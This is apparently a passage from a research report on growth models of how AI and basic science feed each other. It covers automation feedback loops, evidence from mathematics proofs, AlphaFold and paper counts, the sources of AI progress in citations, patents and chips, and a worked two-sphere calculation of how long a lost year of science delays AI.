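To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a single stock of ideas that makes both machines and people more productive. This stock covers research in general, not basic science specifically. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, so faster research leads to earlier automation, unlike in most single-stock models. Automation raises output, part of which funds research. Research and automation therefore affect each other, but as in other single-stock models, AI research has no stock of its own.

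The long-run outcome depends on the strength of this loop. If the future resembles the past, 1% more output pays for 1% more research, which eventually adds a third of 1% to the stock of ideas. Machines then become 1.4% more productive and people 0.2%. Together with the extra investment that follows, this raises output by 0.95%. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, output rises by 2.06% instead, and growth explodes in the strict sense.

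| | History continues | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the loop | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person | 2% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at first, over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Eventual outcome | 19% a year | infinite income shortly before 2060 |

The last row assumes that the share of tasks people do keeps shrinking towards zero. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth in both futures eventually falls to a low rate set by how fast people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the first future, nobody could tell the two cases apart for about 75 years, because growth follows almost the same path until few human tasks are left.

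A strength of 0.95 is only just below 1. It depends on machines earning about 36% of income in the long run, and by the model's formula a share of 38% would be enough for an explosion. The January draft used much the same history but an elasticity between tasks of 0.5 instead of 0.3, which raised the loop's strength to 1.40 and made growth explode. Both versions forecast a slow acceleration over the next few decades, but their long-run forecasts differ.

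In one model run in the same draft, Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI makes all research 25% more productive, on top of the automation already in the model. After 20 years, output per person is 22% above its old trend, compared with 4% without the boost. In the simpler single-stock models, a 25% gain in research productivity eventually adds only about 7% to the stock of ideas. The effect on output is larger in Jones and Tonetti's model because ideas improve machines and let them replace people sooner.

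Some of the smaller estimates in this work need closer examination. In one exercise, AI does all cognitive work, which makes up a third of the economy by value, with unlimited productivity, yet output rises by less than a fifth. The calculation assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already there, the same equation would give a rise of about 48%, even with no new capital.

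Critics mostly dispute the pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that machines will take over tasks much earlier than even the fast scenario allows, bringing growth to at least 30% a year by 2040. Data on tractors, spreadsheets and industrial robots can't settle that disagreement, because they show how quickly people automated tasks one at a time, whereas a general AI system might take over many at once.

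### Fifty years of biology in five?

Agrawal and colleagues contrast two forecasts that differ mainly in what they assume about science. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.55% in ten years, and GDP by at most 0.9%. He leaves out any change in how science works, because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. His estimate therefore sets the link from AI to science to zero. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. (As Agrawal and colleagues note, the heads of AI companies gain from optimism when they raise money.)

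Amodei forecasts a tenfold acceleration. Under the ceiling formula, with an elasticity of one half, this is possible only if the tasks AI can't do account for no more than 32% of what biology and medicine now spend on research. The limit is 20% at an elasticity of 0.3 and 46% at two thirds. These limits assume unlimited AI and the present budget. A bigger budget would relax them, since spending on trials and laboratories can grow too. The disagreement is then about how much of biology consists of growing cells, treating animals and following patients, and how much of that work robots or simulations can replace.

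Agrawal and colleagues take a middle position. They expect AI to transform the search through huge numbers of possible molecules or designs, but they also expect human judgement to stay necessary and think experiments and clinical trials may hold back results for a long time. Their model doesn't fully reflect this, because it multiplies together productivity in finding questions, finding ideas, finding designs and testing. A hundredfold gain in design therefore makes science a hundred times as productive even if testing never improves. The formula with an elasticity below 1 fits their expectations better.

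### Fields without laboratories

Benjamin Jones gives pure mathematics and software design as examples of fields where thinking is nearly all the work and AI could multiply progress enormously. Results from autumn 2026 support his view. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how many steps certain basic computations need. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The next day, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply integers and compute Fourier transforms in slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Experts had widely believed that n log n was the best possible for multiplication. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional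 Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, with a computer-checked proof of the main result, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

None of these results required an experiment, and software can check a proof written in a suitable language. For solving well-defined problems, u in these fields now looks very small.

How much AI speeds up mathematics depends on the goal. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), twenty-five Fields medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems but said that the real aim is understanding, for which solutions are only a proxy. People still have to read and absorb a proof, and AI doesn't make that a hundred times faster. A new result may also have little practical use. One of the refuted assumptions put the exponent in a running time at 2, and the new algorithm lowers it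 to 1.9992, which saves about 1% of the steps for a million items, before counting any overhead. Proving theorems faster is therefore not the same as developing technology faster, and how much of the speedup helps improve AI is a separate question.

### Proteins

Among fields with laboratories, structural biology offers the best natural experiment. Finding the three-dimensional shape of one protein has historically taken months or years of expensive laboratory work, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2's predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins at once. The time and expense of one research task suddenly fell to almost nothing, which is close to what the formula describes.

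Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, find that biologists kept determining protein structures by experiment at nearly the same rate. They seem to use AI predictions to help with experiments instead of replacing them. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that had one. Early drug development hasn't yet shifted towards these proteins.

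With an elasticity of one half, the formula predicts a rise of that size if finding the structure used to account for 7% to 15% of the cost of the research. The match is loose, because some of the rise must come from researchers switching from other proteins, which adds nothing to the total. Still, it suggests that even a Nobel-winning advance can increase research in the neighbouring field by tens of per cent rather than several-fold.

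Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reach a different conclusion about experiments from Hill and Stein. Using differences in prediction quality across about 530,000 proteins, they estimate that experimental results deposited in the public database rose by 41% for proteins that AlphaFold2 covered well. Follow-up results on proteins already studied rose by 64%. The findings may conflict partly because the studies make different comparisons. If scientists move from badly predicted proteins to well predicted ones, experiments on the second group rise relative to the first, even if the total number hardly changes. Hill and Stein also see a shift towards less-studied proteins, while Mohnen and Gans see one towards proteins closer to existing knowledge.

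Designing new proteins is harder than predicting the shapes of existing ones. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins. About 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Because nobody knows beforehand which designs will work, a laboratory has to make and test about nine for each one that binds. Binding is also an early step in developing a drug, which must then be potent, cause few side effects, and pass tests in cells, animals and people.

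AI can also reduce the cost of testing. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes "self-driving" laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. These laboratories address the bottleneck directly by increasing the share of physical tasks that machines can do. They can run many experiments in parallel, but they can't make a mouse age faster, so long trials will remain slow.

### What counts of papers can and can't measure

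Most studies of science as a whole count papers. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues) examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, excluding mathematics and computer science. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. The advantage remained when the study compared scientists at similar points early in their careers. But ambitious scientists with well-funded laboratories may take up new tools sooner, which could help explain the advantage, and most of the data predate the era of language models.

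Estimates for language models are lower and no easier to interpret. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study by Kusumegi and colleagues of 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). Authors who began using AI produced 36% more papers on arXiv, which is strong in mathematics, physics and computer science, 53% more on the biology server bioRxiv, and 60% more on SSRN, which serves the social sciences. The researchers counted an author as using AI once a text detector flagged one of their papers. Writing more papers gives an author more chances of being flagged, so the method tends to pick out people whose output is already rising. Placebo tests find similar increases even where AI has no effect.

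The order of the three figures also suggests that they don't measure scientific progress. Biologists gained more than mathematicians and computer scientists, when their need for laboratories should have made them gain less. The most likely explanation is that AI speeds up writing, which every field does. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that the same preprint data contain an influx of manuscripts with more complex language and weaker substance. A model that used the extra papers to measure AI's effect on science would overstate the link, possibly by a lot.

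Evidence on whether AI improves the quality of research is mixed. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) score over a million papers from 2004 to 2024 on creativity, a measure that combines novelty with citations. Papers that use AI are 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to score in the top tenth. Researchers who apply existing AI tools mostly combine known ideas in unusual ways, while those who adapt AI to their own problem more often introduce new concepts. AI's popularity may explain part of the result, since AI papers attract citations anyway. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) covers 46 fields and also finds that AI-based work receives more citations, but that it has more retractions and concentrates on fewer topics.

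Hao and colleagues also measure that concentration by placing papers on a map of subject matter. They find that batches of AI papers cover 4.63% less ground than batches of other papers. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so the figure does not mean that science as a whole shrank by 4.63%. The result suggests that AI has so far drawn researchers towards questions with plenty of data.

The pull toward familiar areas may reverse as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes theoretical work by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes it easier to fill gaps in familiar areas, so researchers do more incremental work, while highly capable AI leads them to explore. Exploration can slow growth for a time, because new results lie further apart and build on each other less. The measured narrowing comes mostly from the use of weaker systems, so it is poor evidence about the effects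 of late-2026 systems.

### Why one spillover number is a poor summary

On present evidence, the link from AI to research is very strong for well-defined problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It is moderate for basic research on proteins, where a nearly free solution to one task brought gains of tens of per cent. It hasn't yet shown up in the early drug development that should follow from that research. For particle physics and other fields that depend on large instruments, the case for a weak link rests more on the formula than on measurements.

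A growth model with one research sector has to average these fields, and the result depends on the method. Suppose two fields are the same size and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. If AI can't speed up the tasks that account for 5% of spending in one field and 70% in the other, the ceilings on their speedups are 400 times and about 2 times. The simple average of these ceilings is 201. Averaging the shares first gives 37.5%, which implies a ceiling of about 7. If the economy needs the results of both fields, and they replace each other no more easily than tasks do within a field, the combined ceiling is about 4. Benjamin Jones calls this case a "double bottleneck", since slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields then hold back the economy.

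The size of a spillover also changes over time. The network models treat it as a fixed percentage gain in one field from a 1% improvement in another. In Benjamin Jones's formula, the immediate gain from 1% better machines equals the machines' share of research spending. If that share is one third and machines become 100 times as productive at the same tasks, the share falls to about 5% because their work has become so cheap. It rises again when AI takes over new tasks. A spillover measured in 2026 could therefore be several times too high or too low a few years later, depending on whether AI has mainly improved at its existing tasks or learned new ones.

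Benjamin Jones proposes measuring the ingredients field by field instead. Researchers would list the tasks behind a real result, compare what AI and people cost on each, and vary the inputs to see which tasks hold back the rest. PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, already divides the work into 8,316 separately gradable parts, and the best system in his 2025 account could do 21% of it. A similar list for a drug or a new chip material would have to include the laboratory work. Which field matters most for a feedback loop depends on where AI gets its ideas. If AI draws on mathematics, the return link starts from a field that AI can speed up enormously, but if it draws on materials science, the loop has to wait for laboratory work.

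## How far AI development has depended on basic science

Clancy left AI out of his model of science because company labs, rather than universities, now drive its progress. This doesn't settle where those labs get their knowledge, or whether more science now would speed AI up. A company could lead the field with ideas that came entirely from universities, or it could depend on a century of past physics research, which new grants can't speed up.

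### Companies build the models, universities write most of the papers

In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 AI models that Epoch AI judged notable, and universities working alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI picks models that advance the state of the art, matter historically or attract many citations, so the list doesn't cover every model released that year.

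The shift took about a decade. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, measured it in several ways, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* sets out their figures:

| Measure of industry's role | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs hired by companies | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
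| Best result on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |

The pattern for papers differs from the pattern for models. Universities wrote 68% of the AI papers published in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and companies wrote 11.5%. Among the 100 most cited AI papers of each year, the number written only by companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Secrecy is a more likely reason for that fall than weaker research, because companies now withhold much of what they learn. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. *Who is leading in AI* (2023) cites an estimate that AI papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as papers without them.

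Companies also depend on universities to train their researchers. In the United States and Canada, 63% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). A cut in university research could therefore slow company labs even if they stopped using academic research, though only after several years, because a doctorate takes that long.

Whether research is done at a company or a university is also a poor guide to whether it is basic science. Brookings describes the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT that Google researchers published in 2017, as a product of basic research that companies put to use almost immediately. The label is debatable, since the researchers wanted better machine translation, but AI research often aims at both understanding and a product. A growth model that assigns all basic science to universities would leave out this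 work, and one that treats the work as outside science would overstate how much AI draws on other fields.

### What AI papers cite

Citations are the usual evidence of which other fields a field draws on. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tracks AI's references to other fields from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. A summary by the same team, *evolution of AI*, adds that reliance on psychology and cognitive science has diminished. *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (2022) describes a similar narrowing towards computer science, mathematics and statistics, followed from 2010 by a spread into many more fields. That spread is mostly into fields that apply AI, so it is evidence that science uses AI, not that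 AI depends on science.

The narrowing is clearest in research on language. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers on language processing. The share of citations going to computer science rose from 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Over the whole period, linguistics received 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. Their index of diversity, the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields, fell from 58% in 1980 to 31% in 2022.

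By this measure, the software behind language models comes close to a separate sphere. But a field can also draw on science indirectly, through another field. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. About 30% of the citations in machine learning went to statistical fields, including statistical physics, and papers on language and computer vision increasingly cited machine learning. Little knowledge flowed back from machine learning to the statistical fields, so in this report's terms the coupling is mostly one-way.

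Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how much language research draws on statistics through machine learning. About 18% of citations in language papers go to machine learning, roughly the same share as go to all fields outside computer science combined. If 30% of machine learning's own sources are statistical, then statistics indirectly supplies around 5% of the language field's sources. That is nearly twice the 2.8% that goes directly to mathematics, and longer citation chains would add more.

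The 30% figure is somewhat uncertain because it relies on a database's labels for papers, and some of those labels are odd. For example, they link research on web search mainly to computational mechanics, a branch of engineering. Li and colleagues also state that AI has come to rely more on outside disciplines, but their measure of the diversity of sources barely changed in 25 years. Field boundaries also change over time. Computer science separated from mathematics only in the 1950s and early 1960s, so work cited as computer science may be work that an earlier generation would have called mathematics.

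Citations are also an imperfect measure of dependence because a paper may cite a result it could easily have done without, and researchers seldom cite what everybody knows, such as the calculus used to train neural networks. Another problem since about 2022 is that a company can use a university's work in an unpublished system and leave no citation, so recent citation counts probably understate what the leading labs take from outside.

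### How far patents are from science

Patents cover applied technology, which conference papers mostly don't. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017; summarized in Kellogg Insight) joined 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles into a single citation network and counted the steps between each patent and the nearest article. A patent that cites an article is at distance one, and a patent that cites such a patent but no article is at distance two (Clancy, *How useful is science*).

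The 61% of patents with some link to science, mentioned earlier, comes from this network. Most linked patents are two to four citation steps from a paper, and most linked papers are equally far from a patent. The distance varies greatly by field. Computer science papers are on average close to one step from a patent, and mathematics papers are further away, according to an account reposted by Brewminate. The delay is also longer when there are more steps. When a patent cites a paper directly, the patent application comes 6.7 years after the paper on average. For papers several steps away, the average delay approaches 20 years.

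A pure mathematician can therefore matter to AI even if no AI company has heard of them. The network doesn't measure how much each link matters, but the value of inventions provides some evidence. Poege, Harhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Science quality and the value of inventions*, matched 4.8 million groups of related patents to 43 million publications and found that patents citing better science tend to be worth considerably more. Good science may have made those inventions better. Companies may also give their most promising projects to the inventors who follow science most closely, in which case the science would deserve less of the credit.

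Patents are also a weak record of AI software. Work (2016) notes in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* that patents aren't an important way for computer science ideas to reach companies. China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024, while American organisations produced more of the notable models. The network is better evidence for chips, where companies patent far more of their methods.

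### Neural networks: from biology to a business

The history of neural networks shows how a technology's sources can change as it matures. In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the neuron as a simple logical device. Some work dates the first recognisable AI research to that year. By the end of the 1960s, neural networks had run into the limits of the computers of the time, and computer scientists had largely abandoned them for systems built on explicit symbols and rules.

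Interest in neural networks returned in the 1980s with a new generation of researchers from several disciplines. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, published an influential account of backpropagation, a method for adjusting each connection in a network to reduce the network's errors. Publications on neural networks rose tenfold between 1980 and 1990. Companies stayed wary because earlier AI products had disappointed them.

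The commercial breakthrough came in 2012, when a University of Toronto team won a major image recognition contest with a neural network trained on two graphics chips made for video games. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $400 million to $600 million. The Transformer followed in 2017, and language models based on it appeared within a year.

Universities were therefore central for most of AI's 70 years, and companies have been central only for the last ten or so. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes the same move from universities to private labs. Someone looking only at the years after 2017 would see companies improving one another's designs and could conclude that AI needs little from other sciences.

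There are exceptions even in those years. In 2015, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley used a technique from thermodynamics to generate images, training a network to reverse a process that gradually turns a picture into random noise. A version developed largely at a Munich university in 2022 became the basis of popular image generators, and the paper describing it became one of the most cited in computer vision. The physics was old, but this use of it reached the public in only seven years.

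Whether more science would have brought AI sooner also depends on what caused the long wait between 1986 and 2012. If slow computers were the main obstacle, doubling research on neural networks in the 1990s might have changed little, while faster progress in chips would have helped a great deal. If researchers were missing ideas that would have worked on the computers of the time, more research could have saved years. Both obstacles probably contributed, since the methods of 2012 included improvements that researchers had found only in the preceding decade.

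### Chips: physics, optics and materials

The history of chips is much less separate from basic science. In 1931, the physicist Alan Wilson used quantum mechanics to explain why some materials, called semiconductors, conduct electricity only weakly, and how impurities change that. In 1947, physicists at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, used a semiconductor to build the first transistor. In the late 1950s, engineers put several transistors on a single piece of semiconductor.

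Making transistors smaller required new light sources. A factory prints a chip's pattern by shining light through or off a mask, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Physicists in Moscow demonstrated the excimer laser, which produces ultraviolet light, in 1970, and chipmakers brought it into production in the 1990s. The next large step was to extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres. Hiroo Kinoshita's group at the Japanese telephone company NTT reported the first images made with it in 1986, and chipmakers started using it in volume production in 2019.

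This took 33 years because engineers needed results from plasma physics, optics and materials science, along with decades of product development. In each machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin every second and turns each into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors are made of dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, each a few nanometres thick.

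| Scientific work | Later use | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the neuron, 1943 | Image recognition breakthrough, 2012 | 69 years |
| Backpropagation paper, 1986 | The same breakthrough | 26 years |
| Image generation from thermodynamics, 2015 | Popular image generators, 2022 | 7 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | First language models based on it, 2018 | 1 year |
| Quantum theory of semiconductors, 1931 | Transistor, 1947 | 16 years |
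| Excimer laser, 1970 | Chip production, 1990s | at least 20 years |
| Extreme ultraviolet images, 1986 | Volume chip production, 2019 | 33 years |

We can't estimate an average lag from these examples because they are all famous successes. They leave out ideas that came to nothing and ideas that haven't yet found a use. Still, lags have become very short in software but not in chip manufacturing.

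Much of this science happened in company labs, such as Bell Labs and NTT's, so the history is stronger evidence that chips depended on physics than that they depended on universities. Not every advance depended on the latest physics. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, with a process that used the older ultraviolet light and printed fine patterns in several passes. It made the A100's successor, the H100, with a process that used extreme ultraviolet. Without the newer light, chips would probably have kept improving for a while, but more slowly and at a higher cost.

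The AI sphere depends almost completely on this manufacturing, because TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip. A model that treats AI software as separate from physics still depends on physics through the chips, even if it holds the number of chips fixed. The history doesn't show how much of the progress in chips came from outside the AI sphere, and that share is needed to correct the measured r of 5.

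### More computing or better ideas?

Science outside AI can affect AI through computing power without being cited. World capacity for AI computing has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI. The cost of a calculation on a graphics chip fell about 500-fold between 2006 and 2024, or by a factor of 1.4 a year. If that rate has also held since 2022, cheaper calculations explain about 29% of the growth in capacity and more spending explains the other 71% (measured in logarithms, so that the yearly factors add up).

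Tadepalli's estimate, from earlier in this report, was that about 46% of the recent growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete came from software. Suppose that the rest came from computing power that grew in line with world capacity. A rough split of recent AI progress is then:

| Source of progress | Share at the recent pace | Share if spending grew 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 46% | 73% |
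| Cheaper calculations | 16% | 25% |
| More spending | 38% | 2% |

The last column assumes that software and chips would keep improving as fast as they do now, which is optimistic for software because researchers need computers for their experiments. But if spending kept growing 2.3-fold a year, as it has recently, it would go from 1% of the economy to all of it in less than six years. Once that growth slows, AI progress will depend more on ideas, including ideas from physics.

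Shares of recent growth also do not show how much AI depends on earlier progress in chips. At an assumed $25,000 per H100, today's computing capacity would cost about $430 billion. At the 2006 cost per calculation, it would cost over $200 trillion, well above the world's yearly output. Companies could not have afforded current AI without the preceding decades of progress in chips.

Improvements in software don't all come from new theory either. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). Stanford HAI credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. This is skilled engineering, and a foundation that funds basic science would have contributed little to it.

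The algorithms that AI systems found in autumn 2026 could in principle be a new way for mathematics to make AI cheaper. But the results in the previous section are step counts, which don't measure the cost of training or running a model, and there is good reason to expect a small effect. Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices of ordinary-sized numbers, whereas the new methods are for Fourier transforms, multiplying very long integers and a few other problems. A method that takes fewer steps can also be no faster in practice if it uses memory less efficiently. To establish a benefit, a company would have to train the same model to the same quality with and without the new algorithm and compare the costs.

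### Would more science now speed AI up?

All this evidence is about what AI used in the past, but the foundation needs to know what an additional grant would do. AI uses linear algebra constantly, for example, but another discovery in linear algebra may not help it at all. Liu and Ma's work with research taxes, described earlier, is more relevant because it finds that fields respond when research in the fields they cite becomes cheaper. However, it gives an average over many technologies and no separate estimate for AI.

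Universities may also find it hard to turn extra money into better AI. In 2021, company models for image recognition were on average 29 times larger than academic ones, as Brookings reports, and Canada's national computing platform could meet only 20% of academic demand for graphics chips. Grants that pay for researchers but not for computers would favour theory, small experiments and work in other sciences. Some of this work could still be useful to AI companies, which have the computers to test it at full scale.

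Timing is easier to judge. If the foundation permanently increases the flow of scientific results, and the delays before AI research can use them follow an exponential distribution, the average delay determines how quickly the boost to research arrives. With an average of 6.7 years, the figure for papers that patents cite directly, 36% of the eventual boost arrives within three years and 99% within 30. With an average of 20 years, 14% arrives within three years and 78% within 30. Leaving out new basic science is therefore a fair approximation in a three-year forecast, particularly if its link to AI is weak, but in a 30-year forecast it removes most of the link.

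AI could shorten these delays. An AI system that reads every new paper in statistics and tests the promising ideas on small models might cut years from the delays in software. Chip manufacturing would benefit less, because its pace depends on work in laboratories and factories.

The company labs' lead is thus a reasonable argument for treating AI as a separate sphere in a model that covers software over a few years. But Clancy's model runs for centuries, and over that time even a weak link to basic science can matter. He judges that a one-year pause in science would eliminate a quarter of a year's technological progress. If this loss affected only the cost of calculations, the growth rates above imply that the pause would eventually delay AI by about two weeks at the recent pace, or about three weeks once spending slows. In Clancy's preferred model, a delay of four to nine days was enough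 to cancel the whole measured benefit of a year of science.

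## One economy computed with the links on and off

This section switches the links on and off one at a time in the same small economy to show how much each one matters. Comparing the growth models' forecasts can't show this because the models differ in so many ways. The calculations below don't come from published models unless a source is named.

In the table, "science" means the research a model includes outside AI. This is basic science in Clancy's model and applied research in Gersbach and colleagues' model. The other models include either research in general or none.

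| Model | Science to AI | AI to science | Output to AI | AI to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy | no | no | no | no |
| Chan and colleagues, software only | no | no | no | no |
| Aghion and colleagues, one stock of ideas | inseparable | yes | yes | yes |
| Jones and Tonetti | yes, through earlier automation | through money | yes | yes |
| GATE | no | no | yes | yes |
| Davidson and colleagues, fitted to data | no | yes | yes | yes |
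| Cunningham and colleagues, full version | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gersbach and colleagues | yes | through people who work in AI | no | yes |
| Mi and colleagues | no | yes | no | through research |

No model in the table combines a separate variable for basic science with knowledge links both to and from AI. The single-stock models come closest to full coupling, but a modeller can't turn off one of their links and keep the other.

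### Two spheres

Give AI and science an ideas production function each, and let the other field's knowledge enter both. AI then grows at the rate

g_AI = v R^λ A^(−β) S^φ

where A is the level of AI, S is the stock of scientific knowledge and R is the input to AI research. If R grows at the rate n, balanced growth now requires λn + φ g_sci = β g_AI, or

g_AI = r n + s g_sci

The term r n is the growth that AI's inputs would sustain alone, and s g_sci is the growth that science adds. The equation for science is the same with the roles reversed.

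Suppose their own inputs sustain growth of 20% a year in AI and 1.3% in science, and s is 0.5 for each link that is on. The 1.3% is the growth rate used earlier for the technology of the whole economy, so "science" in this example is research in general. The 20% and the 0.5 are invented. With both links on, each growth rate depends on the other, and solving the two equations together gives

g_AI = (20% + 0.5 × 1.3%) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 27.5%

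| Links | Growth of AI | Growth of science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.3% |
| Science to AI only | 20.7% | 1.3% |
| AI to science only | 20% | 11.3% |
| Both | 27.5% | 15.1% |
| Both, with s = 0.7 | 41% | 30% |
| Both, with s = 0.9 | 111% | 102% |

The two links have equal strength, but the one from AI to science has a larger effect because AI grows much faster on its own. Adding half of AI's 20% growth makes science grow almost nine times as fast, while adding half of science's 1.3% raises AI's growth by only 0.65 points. The link from science to AI adds 7.5 points, however, when AI is also speeding up science. Anyone who tests the links one at a time and drops those with little effect would therefore drop this one by mistake.

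The last two rows show how quickly the results change as the links get stronger. Growth explodes in the strict sense once the product of the two values of s exceeds 1, which is the network model's eigenvalue condition for two fields.

An s of 0.5 is probably too high for the link from AI to science. With the economy-wide β of 3.1, it means 1% better AI makes research 1.55% more productive. If AI helps only by doing research tasks, s equals the share of tasks it does times science's own returns to research. Even at full automation, s would be only 0.32. Lowering s to 0.32 for this link, with science's other inputs unchanged, reduces science's growth rate from 11.3% to 7.7% when only this link is on. With both links on, AI then grows at 24.6% and science at 9.2%.

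The economy also takes a long time to reach these growth rates. Suppose both links switch on today at the original strength of 0.5, with β at 3.1 for science and 0.83 for AI (which gives AI returns of 1.2 if λ is 1). AI is growing at 20.4% after three years and 22.8% after ten, still well short of 27.5%. Science reaches about 3% after three years and 10% after ten. A three-year forecast that ignored both links would miss AI's growth rate by less than half a percentage point, but would get science's wrong by more than a factor of two.

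### How long a lost year of science delays AI

Now keep only the link from science to AI, and suppose science falls one year behind. Its stock of knowledge is then 1.3% lower than it would have been, and AI eventually ends up 0.65% lower. AI grows by 20.65% a year, so it makes up 0.65% in

0.5 × 1.3 / 20.65 = 0.031 years

or about 11 days. If AI's own inputs sustained growth of only 2% a year, the delay would be 0.65/2.65 of a year, or about three months.

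The fraction is the share of AI's growth that comes from science. When science supplies 3% of AI's progress, losing a year of science delays AI by 3% of a year, or about 11 days. The earlier estimate of two weeks for cheaper calculations was larger because they supply about 16% of recent AI progress. General research supplies less because productivity in the whole economy grows far more slowly than chips improve. If the parts of science that AI uses advance faster than average, 11 days is too low.

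Turning on the link from AI back to science doesn't change the delay, provided the loss to science is lasting. The feedback makes the shortfall in AI a third larger, but AI also grows a third faster, so making up the shortfall takes the same time.

The delays are upper limits if science loses a year only once. The missed discoveries remain available and are easier than those at the frontier, so science gradually catches up. With the same values of β as before, half the gap closes in about 17 years. AI also responds slowly, so the gap narrows before it can have its full effect on AI.

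| AI growth from its own inputs | Delay if science stays a year behind | Longest delay after a one-time loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% a year | 2 days | 2 days, after 4 years |
| 20% a year | 11 days | 7 days, after 11 years |
| 2% a year | 90 days | 24 days, after 33 years |

The top row is close to the recent pace of AI software progress, so treating AI as a separate sphere works best while its own inputs are growing quickly, and less well if spending on AI levels off.

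A foundation that permanently makes research 10% more productive puts science about 2.4 years ahead for good, so the middle column applies. AI eventually arrives about four weeks early if its own inputs contribute 20% growth, and seven months early if they contribute 2%.

### Restoring the missing links in the network

The two-sphere example uses invented growth rates. The calibrated network of Davidson and colleagues has measured returns to research but no direct knowledge links. Its condition for an explosion was

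1·fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA + fY > 1

where the f terms are AI's shares of tasks in software research, hardware research, general research and production. General research is again broader than basic science.

The first link runs from general research to software, with φ = 0.3, an invented value because nobody has measured it. Software has a β of 1, so s is also 0.3. When AI labour rises by 1%, general knowledge eventually rises by 0.32·fA%. In the original calibration, that knowledge only raises output, which pays for more chips, and this accounts for the coefficient of 0.53 on fA. With the link on, the same knowledge also improves software by 0.3 × 0.32·fA%, or about 0.10·fA%, which raises the coefficient to 0.63. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the share needed for an explosion falls only from 13.3% to 13.1%.

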